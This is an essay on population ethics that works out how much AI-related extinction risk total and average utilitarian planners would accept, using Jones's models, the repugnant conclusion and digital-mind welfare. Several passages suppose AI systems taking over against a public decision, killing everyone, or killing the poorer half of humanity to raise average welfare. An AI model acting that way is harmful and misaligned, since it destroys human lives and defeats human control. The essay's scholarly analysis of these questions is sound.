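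- In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people*, a question on a forecasting site, the median of 22 forecasters was about 67,000 digital people. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can.

Shiller's numbers overstate the amount of experience if many systems run only occasionally. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. If all 870 million minds ran that little, their total running time would equal that of 31 million minds running constantly. The survey's figure of a trillion refers instead to the capacity to be benefited or harmed, so a trillion suffering minds would meet the threshold as well as a trillion happy ones.

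Even a small chance that digital minds count can largely determine how much extinction risk is acceptable on the total view. Suppose there are 10 billion people at a welfare of 6 without AI, and AI raises their welfare to 6.9 without adding any humans. The acceptable risk is then 13%. If AI also creates a trillion digital minds at a welfare of 6, the acceptable risk rises to 99%. If there is only a 1% chance that those minds have any welfare, it is still 53%. But if their average welfare is −0.01, abundance is slightly worse than doing without AI, and no risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on whether these minds have welfare and whether it is positive, and we know very little about either.

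### Flourishing AIs and no humans

Digital minds also change the value of human extinction, because AIs that survive us and live well would be successors of the kind Greaves describes. Under total utilitarianism, 10 billion AIs at a welfare of 6 would be as good as the example's future without AI. If human extinction reliably led to that outcome, any extinction risk would therefore be acceptable. A 1% chance of a trillion such AIs after human extinction would have the same expected value.

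Total utilitarians give equal weight to equal welfare in any species, so if AIs could produce more happiness from the same resources, the best future in their view would give those resources to AIs. *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might act on this reasoning. It cites a distinction that Bostrom's former institute sometimes made between x-risk, a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, and hx-risk, a threat to humans in particular. A future where AIs thrive after humanity disappears would be a disaster only in the second sense.

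The commentary allows that perhaps none of the influential people at these companies would endorse human extinction. Its concern is a choice between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the possibility of vast numbers of happy AIs. For example, the public might vote to keep humans in control, and utilitarians who considered this a terrible loss might release AIs capable of taking over.

The evidence about what people at AI companies would do is thin. The commentary cites an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. Much of the other evidence consists of personal connections, such as marriages and shared houses, between Anthropic staff and people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These connections are weak evidence of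 how much extinction risk anyone would accept.

The commentary seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but a utilitarian could object that an AI that kills everyone might not create happy minds. It might have no experiences, or create minds that suffer. Suppose a trillion happy AIs are certain if humans survive but only 1% likely if humans die out. A total utilitarian would still accept any extinction risk rather than go without AI forever. But reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth about as much as the entire future without AI, so if waiting were possible, there would be an overwhelming reason to make the AI safer first.

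This reply depends on AIs being much less likely to flourish without us. If they would do equally well with or without us, human survival adds only about 1% to the value of the future in this example. The commentary discusses a compromise described by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in which AIs with a much greater capacity for welfare get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. That would keep people alive while taking little from the AIs. But if AIs could produce more welfare than humans from even that last 0.01%, a strict total utilitarian would have no direct reason to leave it to us.

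The commentary's alternative, Eigenism, weights each individual's welfare by how closely connected we are to them. A planner might adopt it to protect humanity from replacement, because it would reduce the weight of unfamiliar digital minds. But it might also reduce the weight of human descendants thousands of years from now, and so of most of the human future.

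## Total utilitarianism: extra people offset the risk one for one

For a total utilitarian, doubling the population is exactly as good as doubling everyone's welfare. Either would justify up to a 50% risk of extinction.

The future without AI is worth 10 × 6 = 60 in both of our static examples, measured in billions of people times welfare. Abundance is worth 100 × 6.9 = 690 in the rich case, which gives a cutoff of 1 − 60/690, or 91%. In the crowded case, abundance is worth only 100, but the cutoff is still 40%.

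### Why numbers escape diminishing returns

Nearly all of the 91% comes from population. The lowest chance of survival that the society should accept is the product of two ratios, one for population and one for welfare:

1 − δ* = (10/100) × (6/6.9) = 8.7%

The cutoff would be 13% if AI raised welfare without adding anyone, and 90% if it added the 90 billion people without raising welfare. With Jones's formula for γ = 2, welfare can never exceed 7, so the welfare ratio can't fall below 6/7 however rich people become, while the population ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero as more people are added.

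Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, but an extra person gets the full value of a life at the prevailing standard of living. Population growth becomes more valuable relative to consumption growth as people get richer. At today's American consumption, one percentage point of population growth is worth six points of consumption growth. At ten times that consumption, with γ = 2, it is worth 69 points.

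The ceiling on welfare may be less rigid than this formula implies. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer living standards from what people will pay to avoid death, and find that American lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual formulas imply roughly a doubling. Their estimate depends heavily on the interest rate, and a rate four points higher would turn the rise into a fall of more than half. Tom Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, mentions that gains could be larger if new products such as medicines keep raising the most welfare that money can buy. Wealth would then count for more in the gamble, though population would still have no ceiling.

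The crowded case is harder to accept. The 10 billion people alive at the decision each have a welfare of 6 without AI and 1 with it, even if humanity survives. At the 40% cutoff, their expected welfare is 0.6, a tenth of what it would be without AI. A total utilitarian is indifferent because the other 90 billion people gain exactly as much in total as the first 10 billion lose.

### Population growth that lasts forever

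In Jones's baseline model, half a point of extra population growth raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. Faster growth raises it further:

| Population growth with AI | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 29% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 77% |
| 1.9% | 95% |
| 2% | 100% |

Population growth of 2% equals the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare. The number of people rises as fast as the weight on each person falls, so every century adds about as much value as the one before, and total value is infinite. Any gamble that leaves some chance of survival is therefore better than a future without AI whose total value is finite.

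The infinity depends on the population growing forever. At 2% a year, today's population would weigh more than the Earth in about 1,500 years. If that growth stopped after a century, with the population at 7.4 times its original size, the cutoff would be 69%. If it stopped after 50 years, the cutoff would be 53%. These are still very large risks, but they're well below 100%, so anyone using the model should specify when the growth stops.

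A continuing risk of extinction after deployment lowers the acceptable risk at deployment. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to annual population growth but also leaves a 0.5% risk of extinction every year after deployment. The two rates cancel, and the acceptable risk at deployment returns to 4.9%, even though society would have only a 37% chance of lasting 200 years.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive this trade-off for a planner who has no reason to discount the future except that people might not be there to enjoy it. On the total view, that planner's discount rate is approximately the yearly extinction risk minus population growth. If M is the yearly extinction risk and n is population growth, total welfare is finite only when

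(1 − M) × (1 + n) < 1

If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.2% a year is enough to make the future infinitely valuable. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that very low risks can have this result, but expect other reasons for discounting to keep the value finite. Many total utilitarians reject those reasons because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever the person lives.

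### Houlden's rule for how long to run the AI

Houlden also adds population growth, at rate n, to Jones's simpler model, in which society chooses how many years to use a dangerous AI and δ is a yearly risk. The expected number of people after T years is then the initial number times e^((n − δ)T), so population growth offsets the risk point for point. The planner should stop when

(δ − n) × v(c) = g

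where g is consumption growth and v(c) is the value of a year of life, as before.

With 10% consumption growth, a 1% yearly risk and γ = 2, Jones's planner ran the AI for four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4.4%. Population growth of 0.5% lowers the effective yearly risk to 0.5%, so the planner continues until a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption instead of ten. By then, 11 years have passed and consumption has tripled, at a total extinction risk of 10.4%.

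The planner would also run the AI for 11 years if its yearly risk were halved, but population growth leads to the same decision without making anyone safer. If the growth comes from births, the people alive at the start would be better off without the AI, because their expected flow utility is 5.97 with the 11-year run and 6 without it. The planner goes ahead because the population has grown by 5.6%.

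Population growth can also lead a planner to use an AI that would otherwise be too dangerous. At a yearly risk of 2%, Jones's planner never turns the AI on. Population growth of 0.5% a year lowers the effective risk to 1.5%, and the planner with γ = 2 then uses the AI for about 11 months. If population growth equals or exceeds the yearly risk, the planner never turns the AI off. If both are 1%, the chance that anyone is alive after 500 years is 0.7%, but the population would then be about 148 times its starting size, so the expected population is unchanged.

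### Counting people in economic growth

We can apply the same accounting to the past. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, calculated how fast consumption per person would have had to grow, with a constant population, to raise total welfare as much as it actually rose. That rate is

g + n × v(c)

This is closely related to Houlden's rule, under which the planner runs the AI until the expected loss from extinction, δ × v(c), reaches this rate.

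Across 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year. With population included, growth was 6.2% a year. Including population raises Mexico's growth from 1.8% to 8.6%, but Japan's only from 3.2% to 4.9%, and Germany falls to the 11th percentile. Worldwide, consumption per person has risen 20-fold since 1500, while the rise in total welfare is equivalent to that from a 3,700-fold increase in consumption.

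Population grew by an average of 1.8% a year in these countries, so the growth rates in the table above are not unusual by historical standards. If AI brought population growth back to 1.8% a year forever, Jones's baseline cutoff would be 91%.

The measured growth rates depend on the zero point for welfare, as the AI cutoffs do. Adhami and colleagues use log utility for their main results. With γ = 2, a year of life at average consumption would have had negative value in 84 of the 101 countries in 1960, so population growth there would have counted as a loss. They also try a formula whose curvature varies with consumption, which keeps those values from going negative. It lowers population-weighted average growth from 5.9% to 4.5%, still well above the 2.8% for consumption alone.

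Adhami and colleagues also assume that being born is worth as much per year as living longer. An American would need nearly 5% more consumption to accept a 1% shorter life, and they assume that the same compensation would be right for a 1% chance of never having been born. We can't check that assumption with evidence on dangerous jobs, because workers who take them risk a shorter life, not never having been born. In an earlier draft, they point out that a catastrophe killing a fifth of a country would be a tragedy even if the survivors consumed as much as before. That's a good reason to object to losing existing people, but someone could agree with it and still see no benefit in creating new ones.

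### Why patience can lead to caution or to recklessness

A planner who discounts the future less has more to lose from extinction, and the philosophical case for caution about extinction often starts from this point. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism treats preventing pandemics as a far better investment than improving the near future. The institute adds that this depends on one's moral view, because extinction would be much less bad if it were no loss that future people never lived.

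Jones finds that greater patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk. The next table uses γ = 2 and assumes that AI makes consumption infinite immediately. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% and the population is constant.

| Effective discount rate without AI | AI adds nobody | AI doubles the population over 139 years | AI adds 0.5% population growth forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 28% | 30% |
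| 1% | 4.8% | 37% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 42% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 48% | 100% |

When AI adds no people, it mostly brings forward wealth that people would reach anyway, which gains them at most 50 units of welfare each. As the discount rate falls, the future at stake grows in value, so this gain becomes a tiny fraction of it and the cutoff approaches zero.

AI might raise population growth permanently, as in Jones's example, where mortality halves and births stay the same. A patient planner then gives great weight to the distant future, when the additional people vastly outnumber the population there would have been without AI. At a discount rate of 0.55%, an extra half a percentage point of population growth makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable as the future without it. If AI only doubles the population, a more patient planner still accepts a higher extinction risk, but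 never above about 50%.

The two results therefore depend on whether AI permanently increases the number of people who will ever live or only makes a good future arrive sooner. *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares a future that ends on a fixed date with one whose end moves when progress speeds up. If the date is fixed, advancing progress by a year removes a year at today's quality of life and adds one at the final quality. Suppose humanity has a million years left and spends nearly all of them in roughly the same excellent condition. An AI that advances progress by a century gains at most 100 excellent years, so the gain justifies an extinction risk of no more than 0.01%.

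If value instead grows by 0.5% a year until humanity ends, advancing progress by a century makes the whole future about 65% more valuable and justifies a risk of 39%, however long the future is. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord concludes that advancing progress can compete with reducing existential risk if value grows exponentially until the end, but that such growth is unlikely over the very long run. Faster progress does harm if it also brings the end forward.

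The longtermist argument for caution seems stronger when a society that declines the AI today could deploy a safer one later. It could then reach the larger population either way, and deploying now would only get it there sooner. In the rich case, each percentage point of extinction risk lowers expected value by 6.9 units, more than a tenth of the value of the entire future without AI. A total utilitarian who would accept a 91% risk as a last resort should therefore still give up a great deal to reduce it.

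Total utilitarians needn't treat extinction as a unique priority, however. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that reducing extinction risk has no such special status in standard population models. Similarly, in Jones's model, increasing the population by 1% at every future date is worth about as much as removing a 1% risk of extinction.

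### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called it the repugnant conclusion in 1984. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In the AI gamble, a large enough population can also make up for a large risk. A total utilitarian would accept a 99% chance of extinction if abundance would produce more than 60 trillion people with a welfare of only 0.1 each.

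Defenders of the total view reply that the conclusion follows from premises that are difficult to give up. Adhami and colleagues summarise proofs that derive total utilitarianism from three such premises and some technical conditions. The first premise is that a change is an improvement if it benefits some members of a fixed population and harms nobody. The second is that inequality is not good in itself. The third is that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make the world worse.

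In the crowded case, the future without AI has 10 billion people at a welfare of 6. Adding 90 billion people at 0.1, without affecting the original group, makes the world no worse, by the premise about adding people. Giving all 100 billion a welfare of 1 then raises total welfare from 69 billion to 100 billion and makes everyone equal, so it seems hard to deny that this is an improvement. The crowded future is therefore better than the future without AI. Repeating these steps leads to a larger population whose lives are barely worth living, and by the same reasoning that future is better still. Anyone who rejects this result has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

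A second defence is that our intuitions about such populations are unreliable. John Broome and other philosophers have argued that nobody can imagine the difference between a billion lives and a trillion. We may also picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one, when by definition it contains more good than bad. Adhami and colleagues also cite a joint statement in which 29 philosophers and economists held that the repugnant conclusion is no reason to reject the total view.

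Limited resources can make the conclusion less relevant in practice. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, calls longtermism the logical limit of the repugnant conclusion, and one commenter on the post replies that on a planet with fixed resources there is a best population size, beyond which total welfare falls. We can work this out with Jones's utility functions. If a planner divides a fixed amount of consumption among as many people as it likes, total welfare is highest when

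v(c) = 1

so that a year of life is worth exactly one year of consumption. With γ = 2, this happens at about $11,400 a year and a welfare of 3.5. The planner would turn 10 billion people with American living standards into 35 billion who are much poorer, but whose lives are far from barely worth living. With log utility the planner would choose about 1.5 trillion people on $270 a year, at a welfare of 1. How close the total view comes to the repugnant conclusion thus depends on how cheaply additional good lives can be produced, and digital minds might be very cheap.

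Adhami and colleagues defend their use of the total view more modestly. Their calculations cover only people who were born or died between 1960 and 2019, so they need the view to be right only for population changes of that size, not for every imaginable population. This defence is reasonable for a growth statistic, but it doesn't help with an AI gamble whose cutoff depends on tens of billions of additional people, let alone trillions.

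### Repeated gambles

Suppose a society accepts a 29% extinction risk because abundance would make the future 1.41 times as valuable, and then gets four more offers on the same terms. A total utilitarian who accepted the first has no reason to refuse the others. After all five, the expected value is unchanged, because the chance that anyone is alive has fallen to 0.71⁵, or 18%, but the survivors' future is 5.5 times as valuable as the original one.

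Houlden mentions a more extreme version, in which each gamble has even odds of causing extinction or slightly more than doubling total welfare. Every such gamble increases expected value, but the chance of surviving ten of them is 1 in 1,024, and a society that always accepts them will almost certainly go extinct.

The 18% figure assumes that the five risks are independent. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a safety method works, surviving the first deployment is evidence that the next is safer. In the best case, a society that survives the first deployment would survive them all, so its chance of surviving all five would be 71%, the same as for one. Independent new dangers, such as those from successive systems with different capabilities, would lower that chance towards 18%.

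The recklessness comes from combining total welfare with risk neutrality. A planner who valued each addition to total welfare less than the last would stop gambling at some point. A regulator could also limit the cumulative risk from all deployments instead of judging each one separately. Such a limit seems sensible under any criterion, but maximising expected total welfare doesn't imply it, so it would have to be added as a constraint.

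### Tiny chances of vast populations

A single gamble can cause the same problem if the possible population is large enough. Suppose successful AI would almost certainly leave 10 billion people at a welfare of 6, the same as without AI, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of adding 10²⁰ people at that welfare. That chance adds 100 billion people to the expected population, so the cutoff is 91%, as in the rich case. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a remote chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything we can expect to happen.

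Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, two philosophers, have proved that any way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback too. If we were guaranteed a future with 10 billion happy people, we could exchange it for a 99% chance of a future with ten times as many. We could then repeat the exchange, each time multiplying the population by ten and the probability by 0.99. Each exchange looks good on the total view, but after a thousand of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. To avoid preferring that gamble to the guaranteed future, we must either refuse some exchange because of a very small loss in probability, however much larger the population would be, or accept that a series of improvements can leave us with something worse.

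So a total utilitarian can defend fanaticism as the least bad option. The practical difficulty is harder to answer, because the cutoff then depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate. In the example, the future without AI had no chance of leading to the vast population. If it had a one in two billion chance, half of what AI offers, the cutoff would fall from 91% to 45%. If the chances were equal, no extinction risk would be acceptable. A government could not find out from any forecast or experiment which of these cases it was in.

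### The total view in public policy

Quiggin thinks governments should not use the total view at all. As Quiggin reads them, early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill wanted policy to promote the welfare of the existing community and of the children who would actually be born, and gave no weight to hypothetical additional people. Quiggin blames the change on Henry Sidgwick, who argued in 1874 that the best population is the one with the greatest total happiness. Economists still mostly evaluate policies for a fixed population, and use averages when they compare different populations.

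The philosopher Chris Bertram objects in the comments that policies affect who is born, so we can't clearly separate actual future children from hypothetical ones. He thinks the absurd results are a reason to reject utilitarianism, not to restrict its scope until they disappear. The objection is especially strong for the AI gamble, because nearly everyone who lives after the first century owes their existence to the decision. A fixed-population model would avoid the question by leaving out most future people.

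Total utilitarianism is still useful for smaller changes in population. A health ministry comparing two programmes could use it to count the years of life each adds and the quality of those years. Adhami and colleagues show how much per-capita figures can leave out, but they decline to draw policy conclusions, such as whether fertility is too low, because that would require estimates of how additional people affect pollution, ideas and human capital.

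Those estimates would be much harder to make for AI. In Jones's baseline model, the total view's cutoff rises from 4.9% to 100% as the AI-era population growth rate goes from zero to 2%, and a policymaker would have to predict that rate for centuries, both with and without the technology. A government could reasonably use the calculation to see which population forecast a proposal relies on, but it should not accept a 29% chance of killing everyone because a model projects an extra half a percentage point of population growth forever.

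## Average utilitarianism: the answer depends on which average

An average utilitarian doesn't need a forecast of population growth. If AI leads to ten times as many people, and they live no better than people would have lived without it, average welfare stays the same and there is no gain to set against the risk of extinction. But different ways of averaging lead to very different cutoffs. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, found six theories that fit the name, depending on whether we average or add up across people and across time, and in what order.

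### Three averages

The per-period average takes the average welfare of everyone alive in each year and adds these yearly averages together, with or without discounting. Growth models that ignore population size use this average. The per-life average is the average lifetime welfare (each person's total over their whole life) of everyone born at about the same time. The all-time average is the average lifetime welfare of everyone who has ever lived or ever will.

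With the per-period average, population size doesn't affect the cutoff. In the rich case, average welfare rises from 6 to 6.9, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%, compared with 91% on the total view. In the crowded case, average welfare falls from 6 to 1, so no risk is acceptable. In Jones's baseline model, the cutoff is 4.9% whatever happens to the population.

The per-period average also doesn't depend on how long people live. The next table shows the acceptable risk for three changes that AI might bring, if we don't discount the future, ignore the transition and give extinction a value of zero.

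| What AI changes | Total view | Per-period average | Per-life average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly welfare rises from 6 to 6.9 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| People live twice as long | 50% | No risk is acceptable | 50% |
| Twice as many people are born | 50% | No risk is acceptable | No risk is acceptable |

The per-life average distinguishes longer lives from additional births, which the total view treats as interchangeable. I think this makes it the more sensible of the two averages for judging AI, because many people would accept some risk to live to 200, but far fewer would accept it so strangers could have more children.

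Leaving out length of life has a worse consequence. If someone's welfare is below the average, their death raises the per-period average from then on. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. That person is extremely happy by our standards, but the per-period average would be higher without them.

The same thing can happen in the AI gamble. Suppose half of humanity consumes twice as much as Americans do today, and the other half consumes half as much as Americans do today. Jones's formula with γ = 2 gives the two groups welfare levels of 6.5 and 5, for an average of 5.75. An AI that painlessly killed the poorer half and changed nothing else would raise the average to 6.5, and a planner using the per-period average would accept up to an 11.5% risk of extinction for that result. The per-life average avoids this because it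 still counts the people who were killed, and their lives contain less welfare than if they had lived on.

### The value of an empty world

The average welfare of an empty population is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Tarsney and Thomas leave empty worlds out of their comparisons for this reason. The 13% and 4.9% cutoffs therefore also depend on assuming that extinction is worth zero.

If extinction has some other value, E, the cutoff in the rich case is

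δ* = (6.9 − 6) / (6.9 − E)

The extinction risk worth taking is 7% if extinction is as bad as a world where everyone has a welfare of −6, and 23% if it is as good as one where everyone has a welfare of 3. Averaging doesn't determine which welfare level to assign to extinction.

Zero is a natural choice if we add up the years, because a year with nobody in it then contributes nothing. Extinction becomes a great loss, since it removes all the future years that would have contributed something. But this choice also makes the last few people extremely important. If a disaster killed nine people in ten and the survivors lived as well as before, the per-period average would stay at 6. It would stay there even if only one person survived at that level, and fall to zero when that person died. A planner using the per-period average would therefore much rather lose a tenth of humanity for certain than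 run a one-in-ten risk of losing everyone. Many people would choose the same, but the planner does so only because losing a tenth of humanity doesn't lower the average.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, runs into a version of this problem while defending the per-life average. Grill groups people by year of birth, averages each group's lifetime welfare and adds up the averages. Suppose 100 people are born in the first year, none in the second and 100 in the third, each with a lifetime welfare of 100. The total is 200. If one birth at the end of the first year happens moments later, in the second year, the total rises to 300.

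Grill's remedy is to average over the 31 years around each date, so that a short gap in births doesn't matter. This smooths the jump, but one happy person born every 31 years would still be worth as much as 100 million equally happy people born every year. Grill could reply that such isolated people would not be happy, because a good life requires a society. That is surely true of humans, but it may be less true of digital minds, which could perhaps live well in very small numbers.

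Another way to deal with risk avoids giving the empty world any value. Tarsney and Thomas mention a proposal to divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people. For the rich case, this gives

[(1 − δ) × 690] / [(1 − δ) × 100] = 6.9

The chance of survival cancels out, so deployment is better than a future at 6 for any extinction risk short of certainty. Averaging therefore supports caution only if we assume that extinction is worth zero, or close to it.

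### Letting the dead into the average

The all-time average doesn't need this assumption, because people have already lived. If humanity dies out, the average is the average welfare of everyone who lived before then.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose their welfare averaged 1, and that another 100 billion people will live at a welfare of 6 if society does without AI. The averages are

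No AI: (100 × 1 + 100 × 6) / 200 = 3.5

Extinction: 1

If AI raises the welfare of those 100 billion future people to 6.9, the average with AI is (100 + 690) / 200 = 3.95. The general formula then gives

δ* = (3.95 − 3.5) / (3.95 − 1) = 15%

If AI instead leads to 1,000 billion future people at 6.9, the average is 7,000 / 1,100 = 6.36, and the cutoff is 53%. Population size matters again, even though this is an average view, because adding happy future people reduces the unhappy past's share of the average. The per-period cutoff would be 13% in both cases.

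The acceptable risk also depends on how well people lived in the past.

| Average welfare of the 100 billion past lives | Cutoff if AI leads to 100 billion future lives | Cutoff if AI leads to 1,000 billion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11% | 51% |
| 1 | 15% | 53% |
| 3 | 23% | 58% |
| 5 | 47% | 71% |
| 6.5 | Any risk is acceptable | Any risk is acceptable |

In the last row, the average is 6.25 without AI but stays at 6.5 if humanity dies out now. Extinction is therefore better than the future without AI, even though everyone in that future would live as well as an average American does today. Deployment leads to either extinction or abundance, and both are better than the future without AI.

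Nobody thinks our ancestors lived so well that future lives would lower the all-time average. But a society that had enjoyed AI abundance for a few centuries might look back on hundreds of billions of excellent lives and expect slightly worse ones to follow. In a similar example from Hurka, past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness and later ones will contain only 90,000 because the climate has changed and there is no more ice and snow, so the all-time average is highest if people stop having children.

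The opposite problem arises if past lives were bad. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone who lives on $1,000 a year has a welfare of −33, and many of the people who have ever lived probably consumed about that much or less. With 100 billion future lives, an average past welfare of −33 would lower the cutoff from 15% to 2.3%. This is partly a fault of the formula, which was already doubtful for people on low incomes today. But someone who averages welfare over all time can't set the problem aside as easily as someone who only looks ahead from American living standards.

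Counting past people in the average makes the acceptable extinction risk depend on history, which seems absurd. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, objected that whether to have a child would depend on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Derek Parfit later made the same point, in a remark quoted by Grill, that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection. In the AI gamble, discovering that past people had a welfare of 5 instead of 1 would raise the acceptable extinction risk from 15% to 47%, though it would change nothing about the AI or anyone the AI could affect.

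I can't think of a convincing explanation for why the Egyptians' happiness should count in favour of our extinction. One might answer that many good theories depend on facts we don't know, but that deals only with the practical difficulty of finding out how the Egyptians lived.

Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, observed that total and average utilitarianism differ most over extinction, which might hardly affect the average welfare of the people who do live. Extinction would indeed hardly change the all-time average if the future would resemble the past. But if welfare is averaged within each period and empty years count as zero, extinction removes nearly everything of value. Two average utilitarians could therefore disagree about whether extinction matters at all.

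### Can we leave the past out?

The obvious repair of averaging only over people who live from now on makes the result depend on an arbitrary boundary. In McMahan's example, the choice is between adding 100,000 people at a welfare of 5 and adding 1,000 people at 50. If the average covers the added people and 10,000 existing people at a welfare of 1, adding the smaller group is better, with an average of 5.45 compared with 4.64. If it also covers a million people who lived recently at a welfare of 1, adding the larger group is better, with an average of 1.36 compared with 1.05.

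People who decide at different times can also work against each other. Tarsney and Thomas describe two average utilitarians, A and B, who each count only the people living after their own decision. A must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be gone before B decides, or one person at −1, who will live after B decides. B must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

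If A creates the person at 0, B ignores them and chooses the one person at 6. A considers this a waste because the average by A's count is only 3. If A creates the person at −1, B has to include them in the average and chooses the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. So A creates a life of suffering to influence B, although both would have preferred an outcome with the person at 0 and the three people at 5. Governments that used this rule for successive decisions about AI could face the same incentive.

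Grill's version avoids the boundary by averaging separately for each year of birth, so ancient Egyptians can't affect whether a life that starts today makes the world better. Grill finds it plausible that what matters about future people is how well each generation lives and that humanity continues, and that the number of people matters little. This version gives our two static cases the same cutoffs as the per-period average, 13% and no acceptable risk.

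The repugnant conclusion comes back in a different form, however, because this view adds up welfare across years, though not across people. Suppose that without AI humanity would last 10,000 years with everyone at a welfare of 6, and that with AI it would last 100,000 years with everyone at 1. If lives are equally long and we don't discount, the AI future is worth 100,000 and the other 60,000, so the acceptable risk is 40%, the same as the total view's cutoff in the crowded case. The additional people make a difference to the average view only if they live one after another rather than at the same time. Grill accepts the trade-off in principle and thinks that a long future is more intuitively valuable than a large population. For readers who find the trade-off unacceptable, Grill suggests giving extra weight to periods with high averages.

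In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that Grill has only moved the Egyptology problem. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the welfare of Egyptians living at the same time, whom the parent could never have heard of. If animals count, parents today might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when swarms of cicadas hatch. Digital minds would make this problem much more serious, because the number that start running each year could be enormous and change very quickly.

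They also show that a sum of averages can go up when everyone becomes worse off. Take three people with lifetime welfares of 11, 21 and 31. The people at 21 and 31 are born in the first period and the person at 11 in the second, so the averages are 26 and 11, for a sum of 37. Now everyone loses one unit, and the person who had 21 is born in the second period. The averages become 30 and 15, for a sum of 45. Both averages rose because the person who moved was below the average of the first generation and above that of the second. I find this more damaging than the Egyptology objection, because a planner could count an AI policy as an improvement just because it changed when people were born, even if it made every person worse off.

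### Animals and other large backgrounds

If we include everyone, humans are a tiny minority. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, which is millions of times the number of humans ever born. They assume that 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time over those 66 million years and that a tenth of them died each year. For all vertebrates over the last 500 million years, they estimate 5 × 10²⁰.

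These animals are part of what Tarsney and Thomas call the background population, the individuals whose number and welfare don't depend on our choice. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

The reason takes only a little algebra. Let the background contain B individuals with an average welfare of b, and suppose our choice adds N people with a welfare of w. The overall average exceeds b by

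N × (w − b) / (N + B)

The numerator is the value of the added people on a critical-level view with α = b. The denominator depends on N, which is how averaging normally cancels out the effect of numbers. But if B is vastly larger than any N we could choose, the denominator is practically the same for every option, so only the numerator affects the ranking. Differences in value also keep nearly the same proportions, so the acceptable extinction risk approaches the risk that is acceptable on the critical-level view.

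The average welfare of past animals is very uncertain. Most of them were small and died young, so Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. An average of zero would make the critical level zero too, which gives total utilitarianism. The next table shows how this affects our two static cases.

| Background population | Rich case | Crowded case |
|---|---|---|
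| None, with extinction worth zero | 13% | No risk is acceptable |
| 100 billion past humans at a welfare of 1 | 85% | No risk is acceptable |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals at an average of 0 | 91% | 40% |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals at an average of −1 | 91% | 65% |

Average utilitarianism becomes very close to total utilitarianism when the average includes animals. Many people are drawn to averaging because it avoids the repugnant conclusion, but with animals included, the crowded future is better than the future without AI and justifies a 40% risk of extinction.

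The background population can be far smaller than 10¹⁷ animals. By the theorem's formula, 125 billion individuals at an average welfare of zero are enough to make the crowded future better than the future without AI. Tarsney and Thomas also weight animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, which fits the view that a mouse should count for much less than a human. They still get the equivalent of about 10¹³ individuals, 80 times as many as the crowded case requires.

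If the future population might be enormous, the average view needs a larger background population to approximate the total view. In Tarsney and Thomas's 2022 working version, 10 billion people are alive now, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, in which case 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will follow. They ask how much of an increase in that chance would be as good as raising the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, the answer is 25 percentage points. With a background of 10¹³ people at an average welfare of zero, it is about 0.0125 points. With 10²⁰, it is 0.0000025 points, almost exactly the same as on the total view.

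They conclude that average utilitarians may have to give great priority to preventing extinction. This is correct when the choice is between present welfare and survival. But in the one-off AI gamble, the same theorem often implies that an average utilitarian should be less cautious, because a larger AI population counts as a benefit. Both results also hold for total utilitarianism.

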